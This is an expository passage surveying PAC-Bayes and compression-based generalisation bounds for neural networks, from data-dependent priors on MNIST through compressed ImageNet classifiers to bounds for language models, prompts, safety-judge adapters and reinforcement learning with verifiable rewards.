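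Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used their certificates to tune networks without a separate validation set. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of MNIST, networks with lower certificates generally had lower test errors, though the relationship was weaker for the deterministic networks than for the noisy ones. An analyst can also use a test set to choose among many networks, with a bound that loosens only with the logarithm of their number, but must fix the list of candidates before looking at the test set.

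The bound can also serve as a regulariser, because its KL term discourages the network from moving far from the prior to fit a few examples. But the noisy network that Dziugaite and colleagues trained on the bound had an error of about 0.20 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.16 for an ordinary ResNet-20 trained without weight decay or artificially altered images.

### How good the prior has to be

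Picard-Weibel and colleagues also prove that, for a wide family of bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on the empirical risks that networks drawn from the prior have on the data in the bound. The family includes any bound, such as the kl and square-root forms, that depends on Q only through its empirical risk and its divergence from P and does not fall when either rises.

The posterior with the lowest bound weights networks with equal training error in proportion to the prior P. Any posterior Q can be changed to do this by redistributing its probability within each group of networks that have the same training error. This leaves the empirical risk unchanged and cannot increase the divergence between Q and P. Computing the best posterior's bound therefore requires only the share of the prior's draws at each level of training error. The architecture and the number of weights affect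 the bound only through these shares.

A prior can give a tight bound without having a low average error, but it must put enough probability on good classifiers. In an example from Picard-Weibel and colleagues, the prior gives equal weight to two classifiers, one perfect on the 500 training examples and the other wrong on half of them. The average error under this prior is 0.25, but the best posterior has a bound of 0.062. A prior that puts all its weight on a single classifier with an error of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.155.

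Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate how much is enough for a bound due to Catoni, which states that, for any λ fixed in advance,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + λ(KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)) + 1/(8nλ).

Suppose a share q of the prior's probability lies on networks with no training errors, and Q is the prior restricted to them. Then KL(Q||P) = ln(1/q), and with the best λ the bound is √((ln(1/q) + ln(1/δ))/2n). This is at most G only if ln(1/q) ≤ 2nG² − ln(1/δ). With G = 0.015, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.035, the right-hand side is 23.6 nats, so q must be at least about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Under their theorem, which also allows for networks that make some errors, the prior must put at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² of its probability on networks with a training error of at most about 1.65%.

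That is a tiny number, but a prior that ignores the data may still fall short of it. Picard-Weibel and colleagues consider a prior whose predictors all sort the digits perfectly into 20 groups, two for each digit, and label the groups at random. The chance that such a predictor has an error below 1.65% is about 10⁻²⁰. They conclude that a data-free prior for a deep network is unlikely to meet the requirement.

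They acknowledge that the threshold is much less strict for tighter bounds. Catoni's bound shrinks only like 1/√n even when the training error is zero, unlike the kl form. With the kl form, a posterior with no training errors can have a divergence of 897 nats and still get a guarantee of 1.5%, so a prior probability of 10⁻³⁸⁹ on perfect networks is enough. If the imagined prior had 100 groups to label, it would label them all correctly with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the guarantee would be 4.4% with Catoni's bound and 0.4% with the kl form. The figure of 5.3 × 10⁻¹² is therefore a requirement of Catoni's bound, not of PAC-Bayes theory in general.

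The general theorem does not depend on this figure, and the experiments are consistent with it. With data-free Gaussian priors, the best certificate in the first table of this section is 0.135, far above 0.015. Priors that favour networks with short descriptions do better on some tasks, which Picard-Weibel and colleagues attribute to compression.

### Whether a certificate explains generalisation

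Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a test set gives a tighter guarantee, but argue that it shows only that a network generalises, not why. A PAC-Bayes bound with a trained prior can also show that the network's final weights are predictable from part of the data, which is a property of the training algorithm.

They tested this on networks trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with Q centred on the weights found from all the data. They centred the prior on the weights of a second network, trained from the same starting weights on an initial fraction of the data, in the same order. The two networks' final weights were much closer to each other than the full-data weights were to the random starting point. Most of the variation between runs therefore arises early in training.

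They also replaced the training examples withheld from the prior with fresh ones, to approximate the best prior for a given fraction of the training data. Once that fraction reached 40%, the fresh examples no longer brought the prior closer to the final weights.

The best certificate in these experiments was about 11% on MNIST. It explains more about ordinary training than the 3.1% certificate that the same researchers obtained by training Q on the bound, but it is several times looser. It also became looser when they trained the networks to a lower training error, which suggests that the last stage of training changes the weights in ways the first part of the data does not predict.

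Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that even a predictable final network needs a prior that already generalises. In the convolutional MNIST network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the divergence between Q and P was only a few nats, so the PAC-Bayes argument accounts only for a very small step from P to Q. Nearly all of the guarantee comes from the error rate of a network trained on 30,000 images, which is only about 1% on the other images, and the certificate measures that rate as a test set does.

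## Bounds from compressed networks, up to language models

A PAC-Bayes bound needs noise when its prior spreads probability smoothly over all weight vectors, because any single vector then has probability zero. A prior that gives positive probability to every network on a list avoids this problem. If it gives more probability to networks that fit into shorter files, a trained network that compresses well has a small KL divergence without any noise. Researchers have used such priors for image classifiers and, since 2023, for language models.

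### A prior over computer files

Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a program that turns files into networks. Suppose that no valid file is the beginning of another, so the end of each file is unambiguous. A sequence of fair coin tosses, written as bits, starts with a given file of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). It cannot start with two different valid files, so these probabilities sum to at most 1. The analyst can therefore give the network h stored in a file of ℓ bits the prior probability P(h) = 2^(−ℓ).

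If Q puts all its probability on h, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)) = ℓ ln 2. An ordinary compressed file may be the beginning of another one, but writing its length in front solves this. About 2 log₂ K bits are enough to write the length K so that the program can tell where the number ends. For a file of K bits, up to a constant below one nat,

KL(Q||P) ≤ K ln 2 + 2 ln K.

Ideally, K would be the length of the shortest file that produces the network. No algorithm can compute that length, but the length of any file that produces the network is an upper bound on it.

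The same result follows without PAC-Bayes theory from the Occam's razor bound, which is the finite-class bound with an unequal share of the failure probability, here P(h)δ, for each network. With probability at least 1−δ, every network satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((K ln 2 + 2 ln K + ln(1/δ))/2n).

The kl form also holds, with the same sum divided by n.

For example, a network that fits into 50 kilobytes takes 400,000 bits, or about 277,000 nats, and the term 2 ln K adds only 26 more. On ImageNet, a standard set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the penalty is then about 0.33. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 4 megabytes, so it would have to be compressed 80-fold to get this penalty.

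The file must contain everything that depends on the training data, including the positions of removed weights and the table of values to which the remaining weights are rounded. If the analyst tried 16 settings and kept the best, recording the choice takes 4 bits. The architecture and any random numbers fixed in advance are part of the program, so they add nothing to the file.

The bound applies to the compressed network, not the original. If compression raises the training error from 5% to 20%, the bound is calculated using 20%. Bounding the original network's error requires a further step, such as the disagreement method of Bazinet and colleagues.

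### Compressed image classifiers

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach*, started from the observation that noise injected into one layer of a trained network shrinks as it passes through the later layers. They replaced each weight matrix by its projections onto a modest number of random matrices fixed in advance. The file then needs only one number per projection. The projection error acts like noise, so it hardly changes the output. If no score on a training example changes by as much as γ/2, the compressed network misclassifies only examples on which the original has a margin of at most γ. With q stored numbers that can each take r values, this gives

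L(compressed network) ≤ L̂_γ(original network) + O(√(q ln r/n)).

The required q depends on how strongly the trained network dampens noise on the training data, instead of on a product of spectral norms. For VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the resulting bound was still vacuous, although it was orders of magnitude smaller than earlier norm-based bounds for the same network, including the covering-number bound of Bartlett and colleagues.

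Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019) obtained the first informative bound on ImageNet in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. They removed most of the weights, rounded the rest to a few shared values and compressed the result. Their Q adds Gaussian noise to the remaining weights, and their prior places a Gaussian around each shared value. Weights that tolerate noise can be recorded less precisely, which reduces the effective file size.

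| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 168 KiB | 5.93 MiB |
| Compressed file | 8.1 KiB | 452 KiB |
| Saving from noise | 1.9 KiB | 102 KiB |
| Effective size | 6.2 KiB | 350 KiB |
| Bound on the error | 46% | 96.5% |

On MNIST, the bound would be about 55% without the saving from noise. The ImageNet bound is only slightly below the 99.9% error of random guessing, whereas a network of this type misclassifies roughly 40% of new photographs. The effective size of 350 KiB is about 1.55 nats per photograph, which gives a square-root penalty of 0.88 before adding the training error, so only the kl form keeps the bound below 100%.

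Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compressed during training instead of afterwards, in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They wrote the weights as

w = w₀ + Av,

where w₀ is the random starting point, A is a fixed random matrix and v is a short vector. Training changes only v, so the file contains v and nothing else about the weights. They also trained the network to work with rounded values of v and encoded common values in fewer bits. If v has 3,000 entries of 3 bits each, for instance, the file takes 9,000 bits, and the penalty with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 is 0.25.

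With a prior chosen without any data, the bounds were 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet. The MNIST bound is lower than the best data-free Gaussian certificate in the previous section, 13.5%, and it applies to a deterministic network. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1%, because the compressed file then only has to encode the change from the pretrained weights. The bound is still valid because the pretrained weights were fixed without using the CIFAR-10 training images.

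### Documents and tokens as examples

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, and this loss has no upper limit. To cap it, researchers mix a small uniform probability into the model's predictions, so that no token's probability can get arbitrarily close to zero.

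Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, trained the 124-million-weight GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They froze the random starting weights and learned only a low-rank change to each weight matrix, restricted to a random subspace. They treated each stretch of 1,024 tokens as one example. Their bound on the loss was 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 bits for a uniform guess over the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A normally trained model of this size has a loss between 4 and 5 bits. They also bounded the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is wrong, at 96.4%.

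OpenWebText contains about nine billion tokens but fewer than nine million such stretches. Counting every token as an example would make a square-root penalty 32 times smaller, but the usual proof requires independent examples, and the tokens in a text are not independent.

The solution is to compare the loss on each token with its average given the preceding text. For a fixed model, let dₖ be the loss on token k minus the average loss if the source of the text drew token k again after the same preceding text. Given any preceding text, dₖ averages zero. If the losses lie in a range of width Δ, the average of e^(λdₖ), given the earlier tokens, is at most e^(λ²Δ²/8). Averaging over one token at a time, from the last to the first, shows that the average of e^(λ(d₁ + … + d_D)) over D tokens is at most e^(λ²Δ²D/8). This is the same limit as for independent examples, so the rest of the proof is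 unchanged.

However, the guarantee then limits only the expected loss on a redrawn next token, averaged over the contexts that occurred in the training text. A model could satisfy it and still predict badly in new documents. A bound that counts documents as examples does cover new documents from the same source, but it has far fewer examples.

### Prompts as hypotheses

When a user adapts a model only by changing its prompt, the compressed file can be the prompt itself. In 2023, Akinwande and colleagues used another language model as the prior, so the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the prior model gives to the chosen prompt. For image classification on ImageNet, their bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

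*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) studies a task with far less data. A search procedure used at most 160 labelled comments to choose a prompt for detecting hate speech with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Conditioning the prior model on a short description of the task made natural prompts for it more probable. The search minimised the bound and found "Is this hate speech?", which had a divergence of 17.4 nats, a training error of 0.131, a test error of 0.112 and a reported bound of 0.468. A prompt chosen for accuracy alone was much longer, with a divergence of 83 nats, a slightly higher test error and a vacuous bound.

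The formula that Madras and colleagues cite gives about 0.61 for these values, not the reported 0.468. The kl form gives about 0.37, so the example still supports an informative bound. A test-set bound from 160 fresh comments with the same error rate would be about 0.2.

Gemini's size does not enter this calculation, because the model is fixed. The same is true of bounds for small changes to a pretrained model. In each case the pretrained model must not have been trained on the examples used in the bound, which is hard to check when the examples are public and the training data are private.

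### Safety judges with adapters of under a hundred bits

Some companies use language models to judge whether another model's output is safe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) studies judges with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights and uses a prior that favours short descriptions of the change made by fine-tuning.

LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that adds a low-rank matrix to each frozen weight matrix. A variant, TinyLoRA, learns only a few numbers, which multiply fixed random matrices. With one such number per layer, stored in 2 bits, the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard 3 need 64 bits. But each layer also needs a 16-bit scale to turn the stored value back into a weight, which adds 512 bits. Lamb and colleagues instead use one scale for all layers, which reduces the total from 576 to 80 bits, or 55 nats.

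The table gives their results for Qwen3Guard with 8 billion weights, at 95% confidence. The bounds for ordinary LoRA were all vacuous.

| Benchmark | Examples | Bound, shared-scale adapter | Test error, shared-scale adapter | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.360 | 0.158 | 0.097 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.265 | 0.143 | 0.107 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.112 |
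| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.169 | 0.162 | 0.141 |

On BeaverTails the bound is less than one percentage point above the test error. The small adapter is less accurate than ordinary LoRA on every benchmark, and on Egida it makes about 60% more errors. Description length affected the bound more than the judge's size did. On average, 2-bit values gave the tightest bounds on the two small benchmarks, but 4-bit values did on the two large ones, where rounding errors mattered more than the saved bits.

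Lamb and colleagues also compared their PAC-Bayes bounds with bounds from held-out examples. Holding out about 10% of the data on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1% on Aegis, was enough to make the held-out bounds tighter than the PAC-Bayes bounds. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within 0.03 of each other. For very small benchmarks, the PAC-Bayes bound has the advantage of leaving all examples available for training.

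### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, rewarding correct answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives bounds for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, trained in this way.

They first trained teachers with ordinary LoRA, then trained students to imitate them, using 16 learned numbers at each of 249 places in the network. Rounding each student's 3,984 numbers to five shared values produced files of 3,426 to 7,987 bits. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy.

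The model's answers are random, so one prompt can earn different rewards. Zhu and colleagues treat each answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and some separately drawn random numbers. The distribution of those numbers does not depend on the model, so the usual proof applies to them as well as to the prompts. With 64 answers to each of 4,096 sampled prompts, the accuracy on new prompts is at least the measured accuracy minus

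(1 + 1/√64) · √((K ln 2 + 2 ln K + ln(3/δ))/2n) + √(ln(3/δ)/(2 · 4,096)).

The second square root accounts for measuring accuracy on a sample of the n prompts. The last column of the table gives the formula's value at δ = 0.05.

| Task | Prompts | File (bits) | Penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
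| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the model's measured accuracy before training, so the training improved its accuracy on new prompts from the same source.

A test set would have given a stronger guarantee here without taking any prompts away from training. Each run trained on at most 12,800 prompts (200 steps of 64), so hundreds of thousands of the prompts counted in the bound were never used. With 4,096 of those as a test set, the penalty would have been 1.9 points.

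### Quantised models that behave alike

Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to a few bits, shortens the model's file. It also allows many different files to produce the same behaviour, much as rescaled weights do in a ReLU network. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) adds up the prior probabilities of all versions of a model that have the same loss on every input. If N equally probable versions behave alike, the description becomes log₂ N bits shorter. In a small example with ternary weights, the description shrank from 15.3 to 11.9 bits.

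They tested this on six four-layer language models with 4-bit weights and 530,000 examples. With ordinary compression, the bounds were 0.63 to 0.67 bits per predicted token. Merging equivalent versions saved between 1,441 and 3,206 bits and lowered the bounds to between 0.60 and 0.66. The improvement is small because even the largest saving is only 0.004 nats per example. The examples came from a fixed, finite collection of text openings, so the guarantee applies only to that collection.

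Eamaz and Soltanalian applied the same idea to larger models to show which weights can change safely. For OLMoE-1B-7B, they identified 27,550 output weights whose signs can change in any combination. With high confidence, the probability that any such combination changes the model's predictions on a new text opening is at most 0.26%. This result certifies that the predictions are stable, but not that they are correct.

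### Coding the training process

A larger model has a larger weight file, even if it has learned no more than a smaller one. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training process instead of the weights. A "teacher" model trains on real text, and a "student" of the same design trains only on text that the teacher selects.

1. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained student and the same random seed, so both can generate the same list of sample texts from the student.
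2. The sender picks a text from the list by a rule that makes the choice distributed exactly as if the teacher had written it. The sender transmits only its position in the list.
3. Both sides train their copies of the student on that text, and repeat the process with the updated student.

Sending the position takes about KL(teacher||student) bits, plus a small logarithmic term. If the two models agree, the message takes only a few bits, however long or unpredictable the text is. Recording the training text itself would take bits for every unpredictable word. The receiver doesn't need the teacher or the real text.

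Sending such messages would be impractical, because the sender would need to search about 2^KL sample texts at each step. But a bound depends only on the length of the messages, so Qiu and colleagues drew texts directly from the teacher and added up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. They estimate that the actual length would differ from the sum by less than 1% for a model with 100 million weights.

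They put this length into a token-level bound that Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues had proved in 2025. With V tokens in the vocabulary and D training tokens, let C be the code length in nats divided by D, leaving aside a negligible confidence term. The bound is

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where Σ is a non-negative term that depends on how much the losses vary.

Qiu and colleagues trained models on two billion characters of OpenWebText, using a vocabulary of 96 characters. As the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character, compared with 4.56 for uniform guessing. The test loss also fell. When they gave each model 20 training characters per weight, the gap between the bound and the training loss was 0.26 nats for the largest model. A gap this small requires a code of at most about half a bit per weight.

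The trend also held on other data, including ordinary web text, and in models of up to about a billion weights. On web text and image data, the code length per weight fell as a power of model size. If this continued, the gap would shrink towards zero, but that is an extrapolation. The guarantee covers only the student and, like any token-level bound, only the contexts in the training text. When Qiu and colleagues trained on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, because the code grew faster than the training loss fell.

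### Counting weights in the same models

Few researchers have computed capacity bounds for the networks in these experiments. Arora and colleagues did so for VGG-19, and Bazinet and colleagues did so in their disagreement study. In both, the compression bounds were far smaller than the norm-based capacity bounds. Zhu and colleagues state that VC and Rademacher bounds are uninformative for language models, but do not compute any.

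A VC bound, which depends on the number of weights, would be vacuous for the ImageNet network of Zhou and colleagues, which had about 1.55 million weights and 1.28 million training images. The student adapters of Zhu and colleagues have only 3,984 learned numbers. At 32 bits each, these take 88,000 nats, and the finite-class penalty on the general-knowledge task would be 0.32. Compressing the numbers to 3,710 bits lowers the penalty to about 0.05. Even the 32-bit count gives an informative bound, because restricting the adapter to so few numbers had already made the class small.

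For language models trained from scratch, Qiu and colleagues make the nearest equivalent comparison, using a file that stores each weight in 4 bits and generously assuming that rounding does no harm. At 20 characters per weight, C is 0.139 nats for any model size. In the 96-character experiment the gap is at least 1.16 nats, more than four times the 0.26 from coding the training process, and it does not shrink as the model grows. A VC bound would be worse still. Even if the VC dimension were no larger than the number of weights and the characters were independent, the VC formula from the first section would give the 247-million-weight model a penalty of about 3, on a loss that cannot exceed 1.
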